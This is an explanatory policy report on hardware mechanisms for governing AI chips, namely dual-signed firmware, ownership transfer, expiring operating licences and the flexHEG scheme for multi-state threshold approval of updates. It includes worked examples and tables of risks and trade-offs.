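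CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (revision 2.1) includes data-centre GPUs and other accelerators in Caliptra's scope. The 2.0 specification lists commitments from Google and Microsoft to include it in their own cloud chips, and from AMD to include it in its server products. The list doesn't specify models, and Google and Microsoft design both general-purpose processors and AI accelerators, so it doesn't establish that any particular accelerator contains Caliptra. Nvidia contributes to Caliptra but isn't on the list.

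The two-signature rule limits abuse only if the chip's owner is independent of its maker, as many of AMD's customers are. When Google designs a chip and runs it in its own data centre, it is both maker and owner. Even if it keeps the two keys in separate departments, the same management can order both signatures and the same court can compel them, much as the Clipper chip's two escrow offices both answered to one president.

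### Changing the owner

An owner's hash stored in fuses is hard to forge but impossible to erase. *Device Ownership Transfer*, a post on the CHIPS Alliance site, argues that permanently fused keys tie hardware to its first owner, so usable servers end up in landfill. The first owner of a resold chip would also keep a veto over its firmware.

OpenTitan, another open-source root of trust, lets each buyer replace the accepted keys. Each chip has a permanent "Silicon Creator" and a "Silicon Owner" that can change. OpenTitan's *Secure Boot* explains that code in read-only memory uses the creator's keys to check the first stage of changeable code. The owner signs the bootloader and the kernel, the main program that runs after it, according to *Ownership Transfer*.

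A draft by OpenTitan describes how a seller can hand over a chip to a buyer without the manufacturer taking part. The seller signs an unlock command that includes a random 64-bit number from the chip, so nobody can reuse an old command. The command can open the chip to any new owner or only to one whose public key the seller names. After delivery, the buyer writes its own keys and settings into a spare memory page and loads firmware signed with one of those keys into the unused half of the chip's storage. If the new firmware starts, the buyer signs an activation command and the chip locks to the new keys. If the firmware doesn't start, the chip starts the old firmware and the buyer can try again.

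The draft gives the owner separate keys: one identifies the owner and signs the settings, others sign firmware, and two more authorise unlocking and activation. It suggests keeping the main key offline and requiring several people to approve its use. A company could do the same with its Caliptra owner key, sharing custody within the organisation without changing the chip.

Caliptra requires both parties to approve the same code, while OpenTitan gives each party control of different code. An OpenTitan owner can write new firmware for the later stages without asking the manufacturer. That is attractive to a buyer who distrusts the manufacturer, but the owner could also remove any reporting function in those stages. A rule meant to bind the owner would have to be enforced by the manufacturer's code or by hardware.

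Caliptra's developers are adding transferable ownership, following an Open Compute Project standard. Hillier and Zhang, the Nvidia engineers who wrote the standard, argue that owners need strong assurance that a device runs only firmware they have explicitly authorised. An owner can install a key that disappears when the power goes off, or use a second key to lock the first in place. The first party to install a key on an unclaimed device becomes its owner, without having to prove a purchase. A smuggler who took delivery of unclaimed AI chips could therefore install a key and gain the same veto as a lawful buyer.

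The standard also lets the maker remove a locked owner key. Hillier and Zhang intend this override for repairs, especially when an owner has lost the unlocking key. The device issues a random number, the maker signs it, and the device returns to its unclaimed state. In Caliptra's version, CHIPS Alliance calls the override key the "highest privilege key in the system". The signature proves that the maker approved the reset, but it doesn't prove that the chip is in a repair shop. A maker with access to the server's management network could perhaps use the override to remove an owner who was refusing an update. It would need a new signature for each chip, and attestation would show that the owner's key was gone. The standard allows makers to let owners disable the override but doesn't require it, and an owner who disabled it and then lost the unlocking key could be left with a useless chip.

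### The owner's signature as a veto

The owner's signature helps most when an update would otherwise be installed without the owner's decision, for example as part of a driver package, by a careless administrator or by an intruder in the management network. In other cases, an operator who controls the host computer can often decline an update by not loading it. The owner can keep its signing key away from the people who run the servers, and if it refuses to sign an update, no chip locked to that key will accept it.

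The invented company's location report grew to include its chips' hourly activity and the identities of their neighbours. If those chips had Caliptra in subsystem mode and the fuses held the hash of the company's public key, the new firmware version would not run until the company signed it. Its engineers could demand an explanation first. But if the company relied on the release notes and signed, it would still get the wider report, and there would be a record of its approval. Caliptra's own firmware is easier to inspect because the code is public and the firmware file identifies the exact source revision it was built from. An owner could compile that revision and compare hashes, if the build process gives identical results each time. The accelerator's other firmware may be as closed as Nvidia's.

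The owner's veto also blocks updates that the public has good reason to want. Suppose a treaty lowers the amount of computation that a cluster may use without notice, and the maker signs firmware with the new limit. An owner who withholds its signature keeps the old limit, though it can't remove that limit as long as the maker's signature is compulsory for that code. Dual signing thus preserves whatever rule both parties last accepted. This protects the owner from gradually widening surveillance, but it makes the firmware a chip ships with unusually important, since later tightening needs the consent of the company being restricted.

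The same rule applies to security patches, so an owner who benefits from a flaw in a governance mechanism can refuse the patch that would fix it. Attestation would expose the refusal, but a regulator could overcome it only with something like the expiring operating licences that Petrie and Aarne propose.

The chipmaker could also weaken the veto if it controls the fuses. If it signs new firmware with a new key and remotely revokes the old key, the old firmware will fail its next boot check, and the owner would have to accept the update or lose the use of the chip. Raising the version counter would have the same effect. CHIPS Alliance wants large cloud companies to be able to return to earlier firmware, and Hillier and Zhang treat the minimum version as the owner's choice. Neither policy protects the owner if the chipmaker can still burn the fuses in practice, so a buyer who wants a real veto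 should ask who can burn them after delivery.

### The tenant has no signature

Most organisations that use large numbers of AI chips rent at least some of them. In Caliptra's terms, the cloud company is the owner, and its customer, the tenant, has no key. Their interests may conflict. A government might ask a cloud company to report how long each customer's training runs last, and the company might agree in order to keep its export approvals. The company would then sign firmware that monitors its customers' work.

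A tenant can still use attestation to decide whether to send work to a chip. One report at the start of a job isn't enough, however, because Caliptra can accept updates without a restart. The cloud company could move from version A to version B, collect extra data, and then move to version C before the next check. To expose this, Caliptra keeps a running record r alongside the hash of the current version. Each time it loads firmware with measurement m, it replaces r with

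H(r ‖ m),

where ‖ means that the two values are joined before hashing. The sequence A, B, C gives a different result from A, C. Given a log of the updates, the tenant can recompute r and see that B ran. A full power cycle clears the record, but would also interrupt the tenant's job. The tenant learns which versions ran, and still needs somebody to explain what B did.

Hillier and Zhang discuss letting the tenant hold the key that approves firmware while the cloud company keeps the key that locks it in place, so that the company can take the machine back when the lease ends. They expect a signing service to handle the agreement about which firmware the tenant's key may approve. If the cloud company also had to keep control of some of the firmware, the chip would need a third layer of signatures, which their standard leaves out of scope. Cloud companies would have reason to resist 3-of-3 approval,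 since a customer renting a server for a week could block an urgent repair, which could leave other customers exposed if they share the chip.

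## Chips that need a licence to keep running

An owner who can refuse new firmware, by withholding a Caliptra signature or not loading the file, can keep an old rule or flaw for as long as the chip works. Operating licences put a time limit on that refusal, because the chip runs only while it has a recent signed permission and the issuer can require new firmware before granting the next one.

### The 2024 proposals

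The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published an early version of the idea in *Secure, Governable Chips* (January 2024). The paper describes a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would stop the chip from operating unless its firmware was valid and up to date. Where a rule required it, the chip would also need a current licence from the manufacturer or a regulator. If somebody found a flaw in the firmware, users "would have no choice but to update".

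Building such a module takes years, so CNAS suggested starting with a firmware update for chips exported to places where smuggling is likely. Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) details a firmware-only design. The design needs secure boot, rollback protection and some memory that the owner can't easily alter, all of which the H100 appears to have, judging by Nvidia's public documents. Petrie guessed that engineers could build a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six. Under an earlier RAND proposal, as Ansari describes it, a chip with an expired licence would drop to 1% of its performance instead of stopping completely. RAND compared this to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that already locks and unlocks processor features by licence.

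Chips already sold need the licensing firmware installed before a licence can restrict them, and their owners could refuse that update. Petrie suggests requiring it by law. Failing that, the government could make the update a condition of easy approval for future chip purchases, or the manufacturer could make it a condition of the warranty. The owner would then raise the chip's rollback counter and prove this with an attestation report. Smugglers have no warranty to lose and would keep the old firmware, so the scheme would mainly restrict chips sold after it began.

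### One licence cycle

Petrie's licence is a small signed file with the identity of one chip, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. His example allows 10¹⁵ cycles. A chip running at two billion cycles a second would use them up in 5.8 days. One cycle of licensing goes as follows:

1. The owner collects the identities of its chips and sends them to the regulator, by email if necessary. The regulator may also ask who the owner is, where the chips are and what they are for.
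2. If the regulator approves, it signs a licence for each chip with its private key. It can send the files through the manufacturer's existing servers, which spares it from running its own.
3. The chip checks the signature against the regulator's public key, which is stored in the firmware. It also checks that the licence names this chip and has a higher number than any licence it has used before. It then records the number and adds the allowance to a meter.
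4. The meter counts down while the chip runs. At zero the chip halts and looks for another licence, and it refuses to compute until it finds one.

The chip stops by itself when no new licence arrives, so the regulator never has to send a command to switch it off. This matters for smuggled chips, which may be in an unknown place with no internet connection.

The third step is awkward to build because an owner who could erase the record of used licences could reuse one licence forever. Petrie's safest option is to record each used licence by burning fuses, but he thinks a chip may have only tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits. Another option is for the chip to send a fresh random number with each request and accept only a licence made for that number. The chip then needs no lasting record, but it has to get a new licence from the regulator every time it restarts. With fuses, switching the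 chip off still wipes out the rest of the current allowance, so an owner would want spare licences ready.

### How a minimum version makes an update compulsory

Rollback protection stops a chip from returning to old firmware, but it doesn't push the chip towards new firmware. A chip that is cut off from the outside world can't even tell that a newer version exists. The minimum version that Petrie and Aarne want to put in each licence solves both problems. The chip accepts the licence only if

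installed version ≥ minimum version.

Suppose a company's chips run version 1 and their licences expire on 30 June. In May the regulator starts naming version 2 in every new licence. The company can run version 1 until the end of June, but from 1 July its chips will not work until it installs version 2. This forces the update without anyone accessing the company's data centre or breaking its security. The regulator could get the same result without naming a version in the licence, by requiring an attestation report that shows version 2 before it signs. Petrie and Aarne describe a broader scheme in which renewal depends on auditors receiving evidence that the owner has used its chips as promised.

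A new rule can take up to the full length of the licence, L, to reach every chip. With 90-day licences, an owner who renewed the day before a new rule can avoid it for 89 more days. If renewals are spread evenly over the calendar, the average delay is L/2, or 45 days. Shorter licences bring the new rule in faster, but they leave the owner less time before the chips stop if the issuer's office closes, its computers fail or its officials disagree. If the issuer stops work for d days, with d less than L, the licences on a share d/L of the chips expire.

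The figures in the table apply if owners renew on the last day and keep no spares. Those in the final column also depend on having 100 unused fuse bits and using one for each licence.

| Licence length | Longest delay to a new rule | Renewals per chip per year | Chips stopped by a one-week failure at the issuer | Time until the fuse bits run out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 180 days | 2 | 4% | 49 years |
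| 90 days | 90 days | 4 | 8% | 25 years |
| 30 days | 30 days | 12 | 23% | 8 years |
| 7 days | 7 days | 52 | All | 23 months |
| 1 day | 1 day | 365 | All | 100 days |

Even the 8% could be serious, since a training run that uses all of a company's chips together may stop when some of them drop out. Spare licences would protect the owner against this, but they also weaken the rule. An owner with r days left on the current licence and s spares can hold out for

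r + s × L

days, which with two spares and 90-day licences comes to as much as 270. Petrie's answer to stockpiling is to make owners prove by attestation that they have used their old licences before they get more. A regulator that is strict about this removes the reserve that would keep a hospital's or a bank's chips running during a strike at the licensing office.

CNAS returned to licensing in December 2024 with *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain*, which lists forcing users to keep their chips updated as one purpose of licensing. The paper adds that licensing need not give anyone the power to shut down chips at will, and that CNAS does not want such a power. This distinction is real for six-month licences but nearly disappears for daily ones, because the issuer can then stop any chip within a day.

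### Thousands of checks on one chip

A firmware licence depends on a single check. An owner who defeats secure boot, perhaps by disturbing the chip's voltage at the right moment, can load firmware that ignores licences. Petrie's later design, in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, repeats the check in thousands of separate circuits called security blocks. Each block controls a small piece of logic that the chip needs, such as an adder or a switch that routes data. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic beside them.

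Every block starts with an allowance of zero when the power comes on. It generates its own 128-bit random number and adds to its allowance when it receives a licence signed for that number. Each operation uses up part of the allowance. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Petrie considers daily licences for most blocks and monthly ones for a simpler type that uses no cryptography.

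Under this design, the manufacturer can no longer use the firmware key to sign an update that removes the licence check. It could still stop the chip if, as Petrie suggests might be done, an ordinary controller on the chip carries the random numbers out and the licences back. An update could make the controller drop those messages, and the blocks would then not get the licences they need to keep running.

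The blocks also have no information about firmware versions. An issuer who wanted to force an update would have to ask for an attestation report before signing, and so would also depend on the chip's attestation key. The hardware makes it much harder to run a chip without permission, but it doesn't make the evidence the issuer uses to grant permission more reliable.

### Foster's plan

Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who designed chips before he entered politics, has tried to bring chip licensing into American law. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) reported in early May that he was planning a bill that would give the Commerce Department six months to write rules for tracking exported chips and for preventing unlicensed chips from starting up. Reuters described preventing startup as the harder of the two to build. The Chip Security Act,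 introduced later that month, left licensing to further study, though Foster thought licensing would eventually prove important.

At the end of May 2025, Foster gave the example of a six-month licence in *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*. Each time the chip starts, it compares the licence's expiry date with a trusted timer, which he says Nvidia's modules already contain, and refuses to start if the licence has expired. If the chip checked only at start-up, it could keep running on an expired licence for as long as it stayed switched on. Petrie's meter prevents this by checking during use. Foster also noted that Nvidia's public documents seem inconsistent about whether its GPUs have a debugging mode that bypasses secure boot. If such a mode exists, the manufacturer would have to remove it from exported chips.

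### Who could hold the licence key

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* leaves open who should issue the licences. Petrie argued in 2024 that the manufacturer probably should not, because it might approve doubtful customers to avoid bad publicity. Foster objects to leaving this to the US president, because scientists he knows in Europe and Asia distrust the American government more than he would once have believed. The table shows what each possible holder could do without anyone else's consent, assuming that the manufacturer keeps the firmware key and that licences name a minimum version.

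| Holder of the licence key | What it could do alone | What it would need others for |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Stop any chip; write new firmware and force every owner to install it | Nothing |
| Exporting state | Stop any chip abroad; force owners to install any version the manufacturer has signed | Writing and signing the firmware |
| Host state | Stop any chip that needs its licence; license smuggled chips; leave the minimum version unchanged | Writing and signing the firmware, including security repairs |
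| Several states, k of n | Nothing, if k is at least 2 and smaller than n | Agreement of k states to renew or to raise the minimum |

The manufacturer is the most dangerous holder because it would have both the firmware update key and the licensing key. Separating the keys helps only if the holders are independent. If an exporting state can order its own manufacturer to sign an update that makes chips report more, and then refuse to license chips without that update, it has the same power in practice as a manufacturer with both keys. The state where the chips are used is better placed to protect its companies from foreign reporting rules, but an exporter that fears smuggling would hardly trust it to stop licensing a local buyer's chips.

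Foster would divide the key among, for example, six countries that control parts of the chip supply chain, so that any four could issue a licence. No president could decide alone, and the system would still work if one country's share were lost because, say, China invaded Taiwan. Any three countries could also block a licence.

Blocking a licence renewal does much more harm than blocking a firmware update, because chips that miss an update keep running the old version, while chips that miss a renewal stop when their current licence ends. Three governments in a dispute with the other three could shut down AI computing in countries outside the dispute just by withholding their signatures. The designers could require fewer signatures to renew a licence on its existing terms than to raise the minimum firmware version, for instance two to renew and five to raise the version. That would protect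 lawful owners from deadlock, but it would also let two governments keep a smuggler's chips running.

Ansari thinks the main obstacle to remote disabling is political, because many states will refuse to give anyone such leverage over them. He adds that people have proposed sharing the power among independent jurisdictions but have not designed the arrangement in detail.

If the manufacturer lost its firmware key, chips would keep running but get no further firmware fixes, whereas they would all stop if the issuer lost every copy of the licence key. In the firmware-only design, the manufacturer could recover by signing an update that contains a new licence key. Recovery would be impossible with the key wired into thousands of circuits, so *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. A thief with a copy of the key could issue unlimited licences,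 so the paper also suggests requiring several parties to sign and using different keys for different batches of chips.

### The case for compulsory updates

A flaw in AMD's server processors shows why a regulator would fear voluntary updates. In September 2024 researchers at Google told AMD about an error in how several generations of its EPYC processors checked the signatures on microcode, which controls how a processor carries out its instructions. According to AMD, somebody with administrator rights could load malicious microcode and break into the protected memory of a customer's program. EPYC processors are general-purpose chips, but AI accelerators rely on the same kind of check to reject unauthorised firmware.

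The protection exists partly to keep administrators out of their customers' data, as heise online's *AMD closes serious microcode vulnerability* explains. So the person who had to install the repair could be the person the protection was meant to keep out. The owner of a governed chip is in the same position when a flaw could be used to bypass a limit on computation.

AMD fixed the error with an update, published the minimum version for each type of processor, and let customers' programs confirm the repair through attestation. A customer could then refuse to send work to an unrepaired machine. A licence issuer could also copy AMD's minimum versions into the next round of licences, after which unrepaired machines would stop.

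Tom's Hardware's *AMD patches a critical microcode vulnerability* dates the original fix to 17 December 2024 and the public announcement to 3 February 2025, a gap that gave customers time to install it. If the chips had needed 90-day licences, and the issuer had required the fixed firmware for every renewal from 17 December, the last owner would have had to update by 17 March, six weeks after the flaw became public. If the issuer had waited for the announcement, the deadline would have been 4 May. In April AMD added a newer generation of processors to its list, and the 90 days for those would have started even later. Ninety-day licences are therefore rather slow for a serious flaw, though much better than no deadline.

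They would also fail if the chip checked its licences in firmware and the owner had already used such a flaw to load its own firmware, because the owner could delete the check before the deadline. Petrie's security blocks would still stop the chip if the issuer could tell a genuine attestation report from one produced by altered firmware.

### What the owner loses

AMD waited seven weeks to announce its fix, which was good security practice but is a problem for anyone worried about surveillance. If a licence issuer had made the fix compulsory in December, owners would have had to install code before anybody could tell them what it was for. A hidden reporting function could be delivered the same way, as a signed file with a vague note and an installation deadline.

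Without licences, the company in the invented example could have stayed on version 1 if it had noticed the wider report in time. With 90-day licences, it has at most 90 days to persuade the manufacturer or the regulator to withdraw version 2. After that, it must accept the wider report or lose the use of its chips. An owner's key in Caliptra would make little difference, because the company could still refuse to sign version 2, but its chips would stop when its licences ran out.

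Supporters of licensed chips have themselves suggested ways to expand reporting and controls. Foster wants owners to report what they are doing with large clusters when they renew their licences, and he hopes that international AI safety conferences will eventually negotiate the conditions. Petrie says that a further firmware update could replace his simple on-off control with finer restrictions on use. CNAS counts it as an advantage that a software update could put new export rules into effect, but also insists that on-chip governance doesn't require secret monitoring. That assurance is a fair description of the first version of the firmware, but it cannot bind whoever signs later versions. The issuer can also widen reporting without changing the firmware, by adding questions to the licence application.

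Separating security fixes from new reporting could preserve some of the benefit of compulsory repair without making the company accept both. A single minimum version doesn't allow this, because version 3, which repairs a flaw, will normally include the extra reporting from version 2. The manufacturer could instead add the repair to the old firmware as version 1.1, and the licence could accept either 1.1 or 3. The company would get the repair and keep the reporting it had agreed to. However, the manufacturer would have to maintain two lines of firmware, and somebody other than the issuer would have to decide what counts as a security fix, because otherwise the issuer could leave 1.1 out of the licence.

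In 2024 Lennart Heim, who had worked on RAND's study of these mechanisms, questioned how much on-chip mechanisms add to ordinary software. For an owner willing to comply, they may add little. A cloud company can run a reporting program on its host computers, as Nvidia's customers do with Fleet Intelligence, and the threat of losing future supplies gives it a reason to leave the program running. But an owner can easily change or delete software on its own computer, as Petrie and Aarne point out, whereas secure boot rejects altered firmware. Petrie concedes that a firmware-only licence would not withstand physical attacks on the chip, but hopes that they would cost too much to repeat on thousands of chips. A licence in firmware therefore adds most against an owner who wants to break the rule but lacks the equipment for such attacks. That description fits smugglers better than governments, yet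 honest buyers of the same chip would also have to accept compulsory updates.

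## The flexHEG proposal: updates signed by several states

An expiring licence can make every owner install an update, so it matters who approves the update. The FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee) proposal contains the fullest published plan for sharing that power among states. Each AI chip would sit inside a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, simpler processor. This guarantee processor would see the data going in and out of the AI chip, and could report on the chip's work or stop work that breaks a rule. The rules would be part of the guarantee processor's firmware, and it would accept new firmware only if enough of the states in an agreement had signed it.

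### From the 2024 memo to the 2025 reports

The idea came from David Dalrymple of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government research funder. The short memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (August 2024) describes firmware that several governments approve together and renew through regular broadcasts to all chips. Tampering with a chip to bypass the rules was meant to destroy it, perhaps by setting off a small charge of nanothermite, which burns extremely hot. According to the memo, governments using such chips would need no chip registry, location tracking or human inspectors. The goal was to have convincing prototypes by the end of 2025.

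Later that month, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) gave the details in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. Each chip would have to install an update about every three months or stop working, and a quorum of authorised parties would have to sign each update. The chip would send information to an outside authority only if its owner had reviewed the message and agreed. Owners could compile the firmware themselves from public source code. The team mentioned an effort to build a proof of concept from ordinary parts for less than $5,000 a unit, most of it for the AI processor, though they did not intend the prototype to meet all their security requirements.

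By April 2025 the same group had become more cautious. They published three reports, beginning with an overview, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, which drops parts of Dalrymple's original idea. Of the other two, one, by Petrie and Aarne, covers the engineering. The other, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), covers treaties, and its appendix on who signs updates is the most detailed part of the scheme.

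The engineering report still expressed hope for large-scale deployment by 2027. It proposes four research projects, on the enclosure, the processor, a log of the chip's computations and automatic checks of that log. Its estimates add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, within a budget of $10 million to $100 million. None of the projects deals with how states would sign, extend or refuse updates.

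### The signature check, line by line

Petrie and Aarne's code for checking an update takes four inputs: the firmware file, a list of signatures labelled with their signers' names, a table of the approvers' public keys, and the number k. Suppose the approvers are five states, A to E, and k is 3. A file arrives with signatures labelled A, A, F, B, C and D, and somebody has forged B's.

1. The processor computes the SHA-256 hash of the file and starts an empty list of accepted signers.
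2. It finds A in the table, checks the first signature against A's public key and the hash, and accepts it. The count is one.
3. It skips the second signature, because it has already counted A.
4. It skips F, who is not in the table.
5. It finds B in the table, but the signature fails the check, so the count stays at one.
6. It accepts C and then D. The count reaches three, so it approves the file. If the list had ended earlier, it would have rejected the file.

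This check counts keys, and there may be fewer independent judgements than keys. If A and B leave their keys with the same contractor, the processor still counts two approvers. The signatures also have no date, so a file that two states signed in 2027 needs only one more signature in 2030, unless the chip's version counter has moved past it by then. Three valid signatures don't show that the code treats all chips alike, so the approvers would have to look for targeted code themselves. They could produce one joint signature instead of separate ones, but the chip usually couldn't determine from it which of them had taken part.

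The whole arrangement also depends on the table of public keys, which the manufacturer would load during assembly. Somebody who secretly loaded a different table into a batch of chips could later send those chips any firmware, without a single state's approval. Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors test about one finished device in a thousand. If the tests caught every bad device they examined, the chance of catching a batch of m bad devices would be

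1 − 0.999^m,

which is 63% for a batch of 1,000 but only about 10% for a batch of 100. A small batch would therefore probably get through. They also want to assign devices to customers at random, so that somebody who had managed to compromise a batch could not count on buying all of it.

### Different thresholds for different changes

Under Petrie and Aarne's proposal, different kinds of update could require different numbers of signatures. A new version of the whole system might need a supermajority, while a smaller majority could change a settings file within a fixed range. With five approvers, four might have to sign new firmware and three a new setting. If the firmware allowed any limit on training between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, three states could move the limit from one end of that range to the other without consulting the remaining two.

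That seems a reasonable way to adjust a limit quickly, but it is riskier for reporting. Suppose the firmware has a setting that makes a chip report anywhere from once a year to once an hour. Four states sign it because they all expect to use the yearly setting, and three of them later choose the hourly one. Approvers would therefore have to judge firmware by the most intrusive settings it allows.

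An update could also change who the approvers are and how many of them must sign. Under a 4-of-5 rule, four states could sign firmware that removes the fifth and lowers the threshold to three. Any three of the remaining four would then control every chip that had installed it. A higher threshold for such changes would help only if the chip could detect them, and new firmware can replace the code that checks approvals. The designers would have to keep that code in a separate part that ordinary updates can't change, or apply the highest threshold to all new firmware.

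### Unanimity or a supermajority

In the basic version, every approver has to sign each update. Aarne and Petrie expect the approvers to be a few major states or groups of states, with smaller countries perhaps sharing one seat. No approver could have a rule forced on it, which should limit the rules to dangers that all of them take seriously. But the state least worried about a danger decides when the others may act on it. Adding approvers makes this worse and slows negotiations in a field that changes quickly.

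A veto becomes dangerous if a state that holds one has secretly escaped the rules. Aarne and Petrie imagine a state that finds a flaw affecting a very large number of chips and uses it to free its own chips from the rules. It could then block any change to the rules that still bind everyone else by withholding its signature. Aarne and Petrie think even the possibility of this could make major states reject an agreement whose rules are enforced on the chips themselves.

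Alternatively, an update could pass with k of n votes. Some states could have more votes than others, and a large multinational company might have enough bargaining power to get a vote too. Aarne and Petrie worry that a coalition could pass a rule to slow down a type of chip or model used mainly by one rival, perhaps to make a leading country share its technology. Major states would therefore insist on enough votes to block an update. They might accept fewer if they couldn't tell in advance who would be outvoted.

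Aarne and Petrie say that when an update needs k of n votes, n − k votes can block it, but the correct number is n − k + 1. If an update needs 4 of 5 votes, it still passes after one refusal, so blocking it takes two. A state that had bargained for n − k votes would wrongly believe it had a veto until the first serious dispute.

### Five approvers in numbers

Suppose there are five approvers with one vote each. Someone wants to pass a bad update, and each approver has a 10% chance of being coerced into signing it. Separately, each has a 10% chance of refusing to sign a good update. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes at first that no approver's behaviour affects another's. The chance that at least m of the five are coerced, or that at least m refuse, is

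P(m) = Σ C(5, j) × 0.1ʲ × 0.9⁵⁻ʲ, adding up the terms from j = m to j = 5,

where C(5, j) is the number of ways to choose j approvers from five. A bad update passes if at least k approvers are coerced, so m = k. A good one fails if at least 5 − k + 1 refuse. For a bad update under a 3-of-5 rule,

P(3) = 10 × 0.001 × 0.81 + 5 × 0.0001 × 0.9 + 0.00001 = 0.00856,

or 0.86%. The table also shows what happens if three of the five are close allies who always act together, so that there is a single 10% chance of coercing all three and a single 10% chance that all three refuse.

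| Rule | Bad update passes: all independent | Bad update passes: three allies | Good update fails: all independent | Good update fails: three allies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-5 | 0.86% | 10% | 0.86% | 10% |
| 4-of-5 | 0.046% | 1.9% | 8.1% | 11% |
| 5-of-5 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 41% | 27% |

If the chips need a new version every three months, the approvers have to agree four times a year. Assuming they decide independently, the chance that at least one good update fails to get enough approvals during the year is 3.4% under a 3-of-5 rule, 29% under 4-of-5 and 88% under 5-of-5. The 4-of-5 rule is therefore a weaker compromise than it seems when considering a single update. Requiring unanimity would cause a crisis in most years unless the approvers could keep the old version running.

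The alliance matters most under 3-of-5, because anyone who can coerce its leading member gets all three allies' signatures. A bad update becomes about twelve times as likely to pass, and the other two states could not stop it. Under unanimity, the alliance makes a bad update a hundred times as likely, though still rare. It also makes a good update less likely to fail, because there are fewer separate governments to persuade.

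Approvers who aren't allies may still share a weakness. Suppose all five rely on the same laboratory to read the code, and there is a 2% chance that somebody bribes it to pass a bad update. That update then has at least a 2% chance of passing under any of the three rules, and 2% is 2,000 times the table's figure for 5-of-5. Raising k can't prevent an error that all the approvers make together, so separate laboratories would protect them more than a higher threshold.

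### Firmware that expires, and extensions

A threshold determines which updates are valid, but an owner could choose not to install one. Aarne and Petrie would therefore write an expiry date into each version of the firmware, which serves the same purpose as a licence that names a minimum version. A clock on the device counts down for, say, three months, and if the owner hasn't installed a newer version by then, the chip locks. The first versions might last only a month, since they would probably contain bugs, and later ones could last longer.

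The flexHEG proposal also discusses leaving updates voluntary and threatening to retaliate against owners whose attestation reports show an old version. A state could exploit this by waiting until everyone else had installed a stricter version, so that for a while only its chips could still do what the new rules forbid.

If the approvers can't agree on the next version before the current one expires, every chip locks. An approver could demand concessions as the expiry date approached, and one that had already freed its own chips could let its rivals' chips stop. Aarne and Petrie propose letting a smaller number of approvers extend the current version's life. An extension might require one signature or a majority.

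Extensions make secret double signing possible. Suppose all five states sign a stricter version 2, and one of them also secretly signs an extension of version 1 for some of its own data centres. The chips there keep running under the old rules, and they cannot detect that the states have agreed on version 2.

The number of states that would have to cheat depends on both thresholds. If k of the n states must sign an update and e must sign an extension, at least k + e − n states will have signed both.

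| Signatures for an update (n = 5) | Signatures for an extension | Fewest approvers who sign both | Refusals that block an extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

In the last row, the one state that voted against version 2 can openly extend version 1 every three months without cheating, so the expiry date no longer forces anyone to switch. One-signature extensions therefore make sense only if updates need unanimity, and even then a single dishonest approver can keep the old version running.

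Aarne and Petrie discuss three remedies for double signing. The simplest is to require more signatures for an extension, but this brings back the threat of a shutdown. With three approvers and a majority rule, two of them could refuse an extension and make demands of the third. Some people might welcome this if it helped a group of states win a fairer share of AI's benefits or stricter safety rules.

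Other states could also ask for proof, through attestation, that a data centre's chips run version 2. Rollback protection would then stop those chips from returning to an earlier version. But a government could claim that some chips had been lost in transit while it ran them in a secret data centre.

The most ambitious remedy would keep each approver's private key inside its own guarantee processor, which would number everything it signed and refuse to approve two versions for the same period. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research. The other states would need to be sure that the approver had no second copy of the key, and the device would be in the hands of a government, which is better equipped than most to break into it. Refusing to approve two versions would also interfere with the parallel repairs that could protect owners from unwanted reporting, since approvers would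 have to sign both the repaired old version and the new one for the same months.

Aarne and Petrie also consider accepting the shutdown. If AI development might endanger everyone, one could argue that it should continue only while all the major parties agree. They think this would be more practical if the veto covered only chips used for research, so that hospitals and others could keep using finished AI models.

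### A fallback that no state can remove

A gentler response to expired firmware would be a fallback ruleset, a simple set of permissions built in permanently. The ruleset might let the chip run any program as long as the chip belonged to a small cluster with a slow connection to the outside. It might also let the chip run particular models that an authority had signed as safe. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a bill of rights for computing. If the fallback allowed most everyday work, the states might not need extensions, and a state without a veto would have less to fear from being outvoted.

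The fallback would let owners avoid new reporting requirements. Petrie and colleagues included it in 2024 so that nobody could use compulsory updates to impose more and more intrusive rules. The hypothetical company whose chips began to report their hourly activity could have returned to the fallback and kept its smaller jobs running, but it could not have trained a large model there, because the fallback deliberately excludes large clusters. The fallback would therefore be least useful to the companies whose work governments most want to watch. Aarne and Petrie expect it to be very hard to build in early versions, and an error in it would be hard to repair.

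### Limits on later rules

Dalrymple's original idea included a stronger protection, in which the rules would limit what later rules could contain so that no update could ever make chips report to an authority. By 2025 he and his co-authors had concluded, in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, that this was probably not feasible, at least at first. It would require a formal language in which engineers could define "phoning home", "backdoor" and "kill switch" exactly, and a permanent layer of firmware that applied those definitions without error.

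The definitions are difficult to get right. Suppose, for example, that the permanent layer stops the guarantee processor from sending messages to governments. A later rule could require a new certificate every week before the chip starts a large job, and a government could issue certificates only to owners who hand over their logs. The chip would send nothing, but its owner would be reporting to the government every week. The overview also makes the political objection that the people with the power to set the rules might not want to limit that power.

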